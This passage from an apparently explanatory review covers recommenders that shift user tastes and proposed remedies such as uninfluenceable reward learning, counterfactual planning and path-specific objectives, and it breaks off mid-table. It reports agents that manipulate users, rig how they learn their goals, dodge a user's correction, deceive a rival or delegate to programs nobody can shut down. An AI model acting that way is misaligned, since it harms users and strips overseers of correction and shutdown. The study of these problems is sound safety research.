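where b again measures how reliably people choose what they value. This choice model is fixed in advance, but the preference dynamics are not. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. The choice model turns these into a prediction of what the user will pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices. Nobody has to observe the preferences themselves.

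To test a new recommender, the designers let it interact with the network instead of with people. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers a feed, and the simulated user picks an item from it. The designers add that choice to the history and repeat the process. This forecasts how users' tastes would develop under the recommender before anyone uses it.

Checking such forecasts requires knowing people's real preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. Even when its model of how users choose was somewhat wrong, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method given the exact rules for how the simulated users changed. Worse models of how users choose also predicted choices less accurately, so designers could look for poor predictions in real data as a warning sign.

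### Penalizing unnatural shifts

A forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid that question by choosing two outcomes they consider fairly safe and penalizing departures from them. One is that the user's tastes stay the same. The other is "natural preference shifts", meaning the way those tastes would develop without a recommender steering them. Ideally, these would be the shifts of a user who could look through all the content on the platform and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the researchers use the tastes a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random.

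The penalized recommender then maximizes the sum, over all steps, of

value to the user now + value to the user at the start + value to the user after natural shifts

The method allows different weights for the three terms, but the experiments used equal weights. If an item is worth 0.9 to the user now, −0.2 to the user at the start and −0.1 to the naturally changed user, it scores 0.6. An item worth 0.5 to all three scores 1.5. The system therefore gets much less reward for making someone love a thing they would otherwise have disliked than it would under an ordinary engagement objective.

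The simulated users tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to see. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that moving people toward those tastes would increase engagement. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender pushed almost everyone into one small region of possible tastes. With the random recommender, users' tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. The average totals were:

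| Judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Naturally shifted preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty scored highest when users rated their choices by the preferences it had led them to, at 7.49. By their initial preferences, the same choices would have scored −0.08. Adding the penalty raised the rating by initial preferences to 6.21 and lowered the rating by current preferences to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 percent, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The myopic recommender without a penalty shifted users' tastes in the same way, though less, so a short horizon did not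 protect them here either.

The researchers trained the penalized recommender to maximize the two added measures, so its higher scores on them are expected. In a better test of the method, the designers had only the learned model, and the penalized recommender scored 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones, nearly as high as before. The learned model was less reliable for judging a manipulative system. Its estimate of the unpenalized recommender's score by initial preferences was 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08, though it still ranked the penalized recommender higher.

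The penalty also depends on an odd idea of what is natural, since a random feed exposes people to things they would never have looked for. The recommender is still rewarded for serving interests that a user has outgrown. With the penalty, the items it chose suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people than reward a system for keeping them the same, since good arguments also change people's minds. Path-specific objectives take this approach by leaving out any reward gained by changing the user.

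### Evidence from real platforms

All these systems ran on simulated users. The clearest evidence that a real feed can change people's views comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. The effects, in standard deviations, depended on which feed people had used before:

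| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility toward the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm favored conservative posts and showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed.

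Switching the algorithm off may have changed nothing because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Unmeasured differences between people who choose each feed could also have contributed, since only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keeping these accounts may also explain why, in an earlier study, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

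A chronological feed is a more realistic inaction policy than a random one, and by that standard X's algorithm influenced people. But the experiment doesn't show that their new views made them more engaged, or that the algorithm favored conservative posts for that reason. The political change could be a side effect of promoting posts that get reactions, or a result of other choices by the company.

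Other experiments found little or no change in attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave some people more partisan recommendations. They detected no polarizing effect across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about months of use. A strategy of accepting fewer clicks now to get more later, like the one in the polarization simulation, would be especially hard to detect in a single session.

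Changing the ranking rule can also push attitudes in a direction its designers chose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in a large field experiment, four of them meant to reduce polarization. It found significant effects on three of ten outcomes specified in advance: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time. It found no significant effects on the other seven, which included mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining personalization with a reward for engagement had the opposite effect, increasing polarization.

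What people watch can change without their tastes changing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which a short-video platform, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed randomly chosen users videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

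Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign revealed this taste, and the recommender kept showing them such videos. The explanation fits the later changes in users' feeds, but it is hard to rule out that the campaign created some of the taste. Either way, the campaign was meant to reduce use, and the recommender's response to it increased use.

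None of these field experiments compared a short horizon with a long one. They show that feeds can change opinions and habits, sometimes for weeks, but not that recommenders on real platforms have learned to change tastes because doing so increases their reward.

### Users who train the recommender

This section has so far treated clicks as evidence of what users like at the time, but people who know that a recommender is learning from them may click for other reasons. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. The researchers also promised half the participants personal recommendations at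 the end, which changed their behavior too. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said they adjusted their behavior on real platforms to influence their recommendations. Some said they ignored songs or videos they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, show why it can make sense for users to choose their clicks strategically. For example, a film service might classify its users as liking horror, comedy or both. One user enjoys four out of five horror films and one out of five comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the service classifies them as liking both and recommends equal numbers, so they enjoy half of what they see. If they ignore all comedies, including the good ones, the service recommends almost only horror and they enjoy about 80 percent. The service also gets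 more clicks.

The problem appears when the service considers a new algorithm, such as one that shows fewer toxic films. The service may infer from its data that this user never watches comedies, and so predict that it will lose clicks. But if the change mostly removed horror films, the user might start clicking on comedies. A learned model of preference dynamics could make the same mistake by treating a tactical change in clicks as a change in taste. Cen and colleagues recommend giving users less reason to be tactical, for instance by offering several algorithms to choose from or better ways to give feedback.

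### Users who watch what they don't value

Some people would like a better feed but keep watching the one they have. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such a user as two decision-makers. A deliberate one decides whether to start a video, and an impulsive one decides how long to keep watching. The algorithm maximizes viewing time.

Suppose tempting videos hold this user for 20 minutes and useful ones for 10, although the user gets more out of the useful ones. If the user starts every video they see, the algorithm gets more watch time by showing tempting ones. To make useful videos the better choice for the algorithm, the user has to refuse more than half of the tempting ones. With each refusal, the user gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later.

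When the algorithm's default reflects many other users who really do prefer the tempting videos, refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. If a useful video is worth r_b to the user and a tempting one r_a, their horizon has to be longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

With values of 10 and 8, users need five recommendations to make up for what they lose by refusing. With values of 10 and 9.5, they need 20, because the improvement is smaller. Users with shorter horizons watch whatever the algorithm recommends.

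Shirali also considers a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. If that effort reduces the user's payoff by 1, the required horizon in the example with values of 10 and 8 falls from 5 to 3.5. The user can tell the algorithm what they want while still watching some of the tempting videos. The effort matters because people who are happy with those videos have no reason to make that effort.

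The model assumes that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves and that users' interests stay fixed during a session. A short-sighted user therefore watches tempting videos without ever coming to prefer them. If watching also changed users' tastes, they could stop wanting to refuse the videos before they had looked far enough ahead to do so.

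## Learning a person's goals from evidence the AI cannot move

The recommender gained from getting a gardener hooked on gossip because its reward followed whatever the user came to like. One proposal for removing that gain is to treat clicks, ratings and requests as evidence about a fact that the system can't alter. Assistance games do this by fixing the person's goal before play begins. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an AI that acts on its reward function while still learning it, so its actions can affect what it learns. They worked out which learning methods treat evidence as being about a fact the AI can't alter, and what goes wrong with methods that don't.

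### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In their running example, a child choosing a career asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names, banker or doctor. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who adopts the banking goal scores 10 and one who adopts the medical goal scores 1.

"Adopt the goal the parent names" is a learning process, meaning a rule that takes everything an agent did and observed and gives a probability to each candidate reward function. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest

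value = Σ P(h) Σ P(R | h) R(h), summed over histories h and reward functions R

where P(h) depends on the policy. Since the reward function the agent ends up with determines its score, it can gain either by doing well or by ending up with an easier goal.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if the answer depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. Formally, each possible environment μ must have its own probabilities P(R | μ), such that

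P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

The child's rule can fall into either category, depending on what the child knows about the parents:

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from mother, father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100%, 0% | Riggable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 50%, 50% | Unriggable, but not uninfluenceable |
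| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50%, 50% | Uninfluenceable |

If a separate coin flip decides each parent's answer, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the goal, so facts about the family alone don't determine it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin flip decides which side a chess program plays, and the program earns a point if that side wins. Before the flip, the program can swap the reward functions for the two sides so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

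Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. Both processes lead to the same best behavior, so replacing one with the other wouldn't stop the chess program from losing on purpose. The counterpart may also need strange goals. In the coin-flip family, if both parents would say banker, the child's reward is 1.5 times the banking score minus half the medical score.

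### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 point whichever goal is right:

| | Score by the banking goal | Score by the medical goal | Goal the child adopts | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
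| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both goals, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that such a certain loss is never optimal under an unriggable process, but that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes one optimal.

They also trained simulated agents in a small grid containing money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned to take the money without asking either of them. Without an answer, it gave each goal a probability of one half, so its expected reward for the money was 5, or 4.9 after one move. Its actual score was −0.1 under the doctor goal that both parents would have named. The agent had enough information to predict their answer, but its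 learning rule used only answers it had actually received.

Whether a learning process is riggable depends on the AI's control over the answer, not on the answer's accuracy, so even a careful process can be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it picks a guard at random and accepts the answer, the process is unriggable, though the AI may well learn the wrong goal. If it waits until it is certain which guard is truthful, the process is riggable, because the AI can avoid becoming certain whenever it expects an inconvenient answer.

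### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an AI to maximize whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write a reward function itself and put that in the envelope. This no longer helps if the designers instead tell the AI to maximize the reward function someone would have written had the designers never switched the AI on.

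The general method picks a fixed safe policy and uses the goal that the AI would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | safe policy, μ) P(R | h), summed over histories h

The AI can depart from the safe policy without changing the answer. If the safe policy is "ask the mother", the child in the example has the banking goal whichever parent they ask. The child therefore asks the father, saves the point and scores 10.

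In the grid, the safe policy was to walk to the mother. The table compares the original agent with one that used this counterfactual method, scoring both by what the mother would have said:

| What the parents would say | Original agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5, after a needless trip to the mother | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin flips | 2.45, after asking the nearer father | 5.0 |
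| Both the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 |

For the recommender, the safe policy might be to show only gardening posts. Under that policy, the gardener would still click on 40 percent of gardening posts and 10 percent of any gossip posts. Based on those tastes, 30 gardening posts score 12 and 30 gossip posts score 3, regardless of how many clicks the gossip actually gets.

To use this method, the AI has to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this with the direct learning used in assistance games. A direct learner needs a choice model, which describes how a person's behavior depends on their goal. Designers have to supply this model because the AI never observes the goal and so can't learn the relationship from data. The usual Boltzmann formula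 does not describe someone whose feedback the AI has tampered with. A counterfactual learner can estimate from experience how people's feedback depends on what happens to them, but whatever produces that feedback has to be stable and work the same way in the real and imagined situations.

Both methods still give the AI a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate a user forcefully to get it. A counterfactual learner may also ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if an assistant books the wrong flight and the user objects, the assistant might ignore the objection because the safe policy would never have booked a flight.

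Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

Preventing an AI from influencing what it learns about a person's goals doesn't necessarily remove its incentive to influence the person. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI whose reward function is always the amount its user smiles. The learning process is unriggable because nothing the AI does can change that reward function, but the AI can still get more reward by drugging the user.

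### Goals and errors look alike

The counterfactual method removes the AI's influence from the answer but not the person's own mistakes. In the grid, the mother's answer was correct by definition. If she might be wrong about her child's interests, the AI needs a choice model to work out what she would want without that error.

It would be convenient to learn that model from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The AI observes only the resulting policy,

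p(R) = observed policy

In one of their examples, Alice decides to stay in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the better cards. Her decision fits both explanations, though the goals are opposites.

They prove that for every reward function, some planner produces exactly the person's observed behavior. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that behavior. More observations don't help, because the theorem already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. This differs from the ambiguity that arises when evaluators see only part of an AI's work. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

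When many explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Some very short explanations are useless, for example that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. Adding just two minus signs to the program for any sensible explanation also produces a reversed version, in which the person has the opposite goals and always plans as badly as possible.

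They argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational.

This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. Each useless explanation has to contain a complete description of the person's behavior. If people do roughly pursue goals, the sensible explanation could be the shortest way to produce that description. The same construction would work in physics, where "nothing existed at first, and then exactly these events happened" fits every observation. But the reversed explanation is still almost as short as the sensible one. It matters more here than in physics because, although both explanations predict the same behavior, an AI that acted on the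 reversed goal would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

### An incentive that comes from doubt

Uncertainty about which behavior reflects a person's real goal can itself give an AI an incentive to influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that could override someone's wishes, for example with drugs or brain surgery, so that the person eagerly pursues something else. Two goals are consistent with how the person would act both with and without the override. Either they want their ordinary life throughout, or they want it unless someone alters them, in which case they want the new thing.

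Suppose the AI gives the second goal a probability of only 1 percent. An ordinary life is worth 10 by either goal. The altered life is worth 9.9 by the first goal and 100 by the second, so the AI compares

leave the person alone: 10

alter the person: 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.8

The learning process can be uninfluenceable, because the AI can't change which goal is the true one, even though the AI still has an incentive to alter the person. Removing that incentive requires excluding such conditional goals or assigning them a low enough probability, and the person's behavior gives no grounds for doing either.

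*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* makes a related objection to assistance games. If the AI assumes that people know their own reward function, it will mistake their biases for preferences and infer complicated goals full of conditions. The post suggests that a learner could refuse to draw conclusions from anything forced on people, though this would depart from Bayes' rule.

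### Modest assumptions and deliberate tests

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that an AI could learn people's goals. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They point to a method that starts with a planner close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. An observer could also look at how someone reaches a decision. If Alice's reasoning uses only the cards, she probably wants the money, but the observer has to know which parts of her reasoning represent cards.

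Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI can identify a user's bias by changing what happens to the user. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options that succeed at different rates, and the AI sees the picks but not the results.

If the user's bias is constant, watching their choices does not reveal it. Suppose two options succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. To the user, the options then seem to succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, whose options actually succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities.

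Confirmation bias is easier to detect. In the model, the more confident the user is in an option, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. The AI can make that option fail repeatedly and see whether the user gives it up. In simulations where the AI also forced the user's choice, this reached 90 percent separation between biased and unbiased users after 16 rounds. It took 27 rounds when the AI intervened only if users picked the option themselves. The test can miss constant biases. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure responds to forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

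These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which already covers what people would do if someone made their choices fail. The test works because Biechy and colleagues make the normative assumption that the user is one of two known types. A real person might stick with a failing option out of habit, or because they have good reason to think it will start to succeed.

The test also influences the people being tested. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that an AI should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend testing people only with their consent and when little is at stake, using real counter-evidence that those people can check.

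## Planning as if the person could not be changed

The counterfactual method changes how an AI learns a person's goals, while another proposal changes how the AI plans. The AI chooses its actions using a model in which it cannot influence people, although they remain as easy to influence as before. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes the general approach, in which the AI finds the best action in a deliberately false model of the world and then performs it in the real one.

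In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Holtman gives an example. A website suggests five posts in a row, and the visitor leaves at the first one they don't click on. They click on a cat post 50 percent of the time and on a panda post 40 percent of the time. But anyone who reads one panda post gets hooked and clicks on every panda post after it. The planning model leaves out this change in taste, so the expected clicks are

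| | In reality | In the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An AI that plans with the false model shows cats, and the website loses about half the clicks it could have had.

### An AI that ignores changes to its own goal

One version of this idea concerns the AI's reward function. Designers may need to correct the reward function while the AI is running, and an AI that foresees the correction may score higher by preventing it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change its reward function directly. An ordinary agent uses these tiles to make its reward function value both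 rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

With current-reward optimization, the agent at step k scores the whole future by the reward function it has at that step, θ_k, instead of by whichever one it will have later, θ_t:

Σ R(s_t; θ_k) instead of Σ R(s_t; θ_t), summed over future steps t

The agent no longer gains anything by giving itself a more generous reward function. But its future reward function will still determine how it acts then, and the best plan depends on whether the agent takes this into account.

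In an invented version of the grid, each rock is worth 1 point under the current reward function. The direct route passes the user and leaves time to move three rocks, while a detour leaves time for only two. After a correction, the agent would move no more rocks. The two plans then score

| | Pass the user | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that foresees the correction | 0 | 2 |
| Agent that ignores it | 3 | 2 |

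The agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The agent that leaves the correction out of its planning walks past the user, is corrected and gathers diamonds instead. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their grid. The second agent stays open to correction because it plans with a false forecast of its own behavior.

This can waste effort, since an agent may carry rocks to the goal area and later have to remove them to make room for diamonds. The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Designers who worry more about accidental changes than about the agent blocking the user's corrections may prefer an agent that foresees changes. They may also get either type without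 choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning may ignore such changes, while some versions of a related algorithm, SARSA, may take them into account.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the same idea to anything an AI should not use as a means to an end, such as a person's political beliefs. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their method has four steps:

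1. Divide the situation into a delicate part, z, and everything else, s.
2. Choose a baseline for how z would develop regardless of the action the AI is considering.
3. Score each action by the reward it would bring if s responded to the action but z followed the baseline.
4. Perform the best action in the real world, observe what actually happened to z, and plan again from there.

They suggest three kinds of baseline. The most principled is to simulate how z would develop under a trusted default policy, much as Carroll and colleagues did to estimate natural preference shifts. A simpler one uses a rule for how z usually changes, and the simplest assumes that z stays as it is. Current-reward optimization is of the simplest kind and treats the reward function as the delicate part. Counterfactual reward learning uses a default policy.

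A path-specific objective gives a recommender no reason either to change its users' interests or to keep them the same. In contrast, *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, points out that penalizing a recommender for changing its users gives it a reason to stop them from developing new interests.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that the ice cream is worth only 1 point on arrival. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path.

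If we now treat the person's position as delicate and use the baseline in which they stay where they are, the short path is still blocked after a push in the altered model. The short path is therefore worth 0, and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent sees this, updates the baseline and takes the short path.

To check these results, the researchers also calculated what each agent would earn if pushing the person subtracted 11 points:

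| Agent | Behavior | Reward | Reward with a penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, but acts at random 10% of the time | Takes the long path unless it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The designers could have used the penalty here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one, as with people's beliefs.

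The objective makes the agent indifferent to the person. In the altered model, pushing them into the river and then taking the long path also earns 1 point, so the agent's only reason not to push is the time it would waste. After an accidental push, the agent goes to get the ice cream, because its objective gives it no reason to help the person out.

### A recommender that still changes its users

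For a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which population-based training had made users' interests change faster. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and training lasted 2,000 steps. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. They then changed the score that the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it no longer rewarded recommenders for changing users' interests.

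Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the change in interests compared with ordinary training. The default policy, which recommended articles at random, worked slightly better than the other two. The recommenders remained about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, looked effective at first but eventually led to more change in interests.

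None of the baselines stopped users' interests from changing. In this simulation, users always become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations alter their interests. An accurate recommender alters them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics, even if it gains nothing from the change.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the change it found in people's views could have been a side effect of the algorithm. If so, a path-specific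 objective might not have prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that the posts a user finds most interesting may also be the ones that radicalize them.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues likewise say that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers. A penalty for changing users could help, but it would bring back the incentive to keep their interests from developing.

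### When the delicate part is hard to separate

Armstrong and Gorman show that an AI can keep manipulating people even after designers have tried to prevent it. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was the reason and buy it. To stop the AI from exploiting this, the designers have it predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

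Suppose a sword and a mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. Losing to an opponent with a mace makes the player overrate maces, and it also teaches them how to use one. The designers treat only the player's opinion as delicate. The AI then has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still thought the two weapons equally good. It has never seen such a player, and two explanations fit everything it has seen:

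| What determines the purchase | After facing a sword | After facing a mace | After facing a mace, with opinion unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's opinion | Sword | Mace | Sword |
| What the player has learned to use | Sword | Mace | Mace |

If the AI adopts the second explanation, it keeps matching players with opponents who carry maces, as it did before the designers intervened. More data may not solve this. The few players who learn about maces without changing their opinion may be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the AI would then base its treatment of everyone on these players.

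Holtman replies that designers could treat what the player has learned as delicate too. But each addition makes the AI worse at its task, and designers who kept adding more might as well choose opponents at random.

Farquhar and colleagues also note that when a plan has more than one step, no experiment can measure the score an action should get, because z would have to develop as if the AI had taken one action while s responded to another. Designers have to calculate the score in a simulation or make further assumptions.

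### When the AI needs to have an effect

Many useful systems work by changing what people believe or do. An AI that ignores these effects can't plan to achieve them. The obstacle model of driving has the same drawback.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, an agent is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise, and a rival wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The rival attacks if the agent retreats. An ordinary agent always defends, which hides its weakness and earns 2.9 points on average. When the researchers removed the effect of the agent's choice on the rival, it learned to retreat when weak and earned 2.8.

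In the other game, the agent knows a number from 0 to 2 and its partner must guess it. The agent can score only through the partner's guess. It usually gains from a correct guess, but 10 percent of the time it would gain more by misleading the partner. With the path to the partner cut, no signal was better than any other, so the agent learned nothing. A different method, shielding, worked in both games. It rejects any new policy that fails a check for deception, so the agent can still learn to be informative. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and the version that Sahbane and colleagues used checks every possible situation, which would be impractical for larger problems.

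A false model can also leave an AI unprepared for what people do. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, examine an AI that gets a compensating reward if the user orders it to shut down, so that it has no reason to encourage or prevent the order. Until the order comes, this AI plans as if it never will. It may therefore delegate work to other programs that nobody can shut down. An improved version plans for both possibilities but ignores its own effect on which one occurs:

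value = E[task reward | the user lets it run] + E[shutdown reward | the user orders a shutdown]

This AI avoids creating programs that it couldn't shut down. However, it has no incentive to make sure the user knows when a shutdown is necessary, because its model leaves out the AI's effect on the user's decision. Carey and Everitt prove that relying on the user's orders is safe if, among other conditions, the AI's best plan happens to leave the user well enough informed.

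### When the person's real goal also changes

The analysis of rocks and diamonds assumes that the user always wants diamonds and that only the agent's reward function changes. Real users can change their minds, sometimes because of what an AI tells them. If the AI's actions can affect the user's real goal, the results change for some designs but not others.

Suppose an AI plans meals for someone who wants them to be cheap, but who would start to care more about nutrition after reading about it:

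| Design | Gain if the user's goal is fixed | Further gain if the goal can change |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward, foresees corrections | Preventing corrections | Keeping the user from reading about nutrition |
| Current reward, ignores corrections | None | None |
| Learns the user's goal, as in an assistance game | Getting better evidence about the goal | Persuading the user to want meals that are easier to provide |
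| Uses the goal it would have learned under a safe policy | Getting better evidence about that goal | None, but it has to predict how the user would have changed |

In the third row, the AI's reward follows whatever the user currently wants. An assistance game protects the user's goal only by assuming that the goal can't change, so removing that assumption removes the protection. The AI in the second row has no reason to interfere with the user's thinking, but its plans may stop making sense when the user changes their mind.

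A path-specific objective could treat the user's beliefs as delicate, but most requests depend on beliefs that the AI is supposed to update. The meal planner, for example, should tell the user that a shop has closed or that a recipe contains nuts. Its designers would have to separate these beliefs from the user's views on what makes a good meal, but a fact about a recipe can change both.

Another option is to train a new AI from scratch after each round of feedback. An AI that changed its raters' minds would then gain nothing from their later ratings. It could still gain by flattering a rater in the answer being rated. The method also wouldn't suit an assistant that has to learn from its user as they work together.

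### Whether an AI can predict changes in belief

A baseline that uses a default policy requires a forecast of how people's beliefs would develop under that policy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested language models on a simpler forecast, predicting a person's belief after a conversation that may have changed it and that the models could read in full. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read the conversation and the first rating and predicted the second.

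| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average error, in points |
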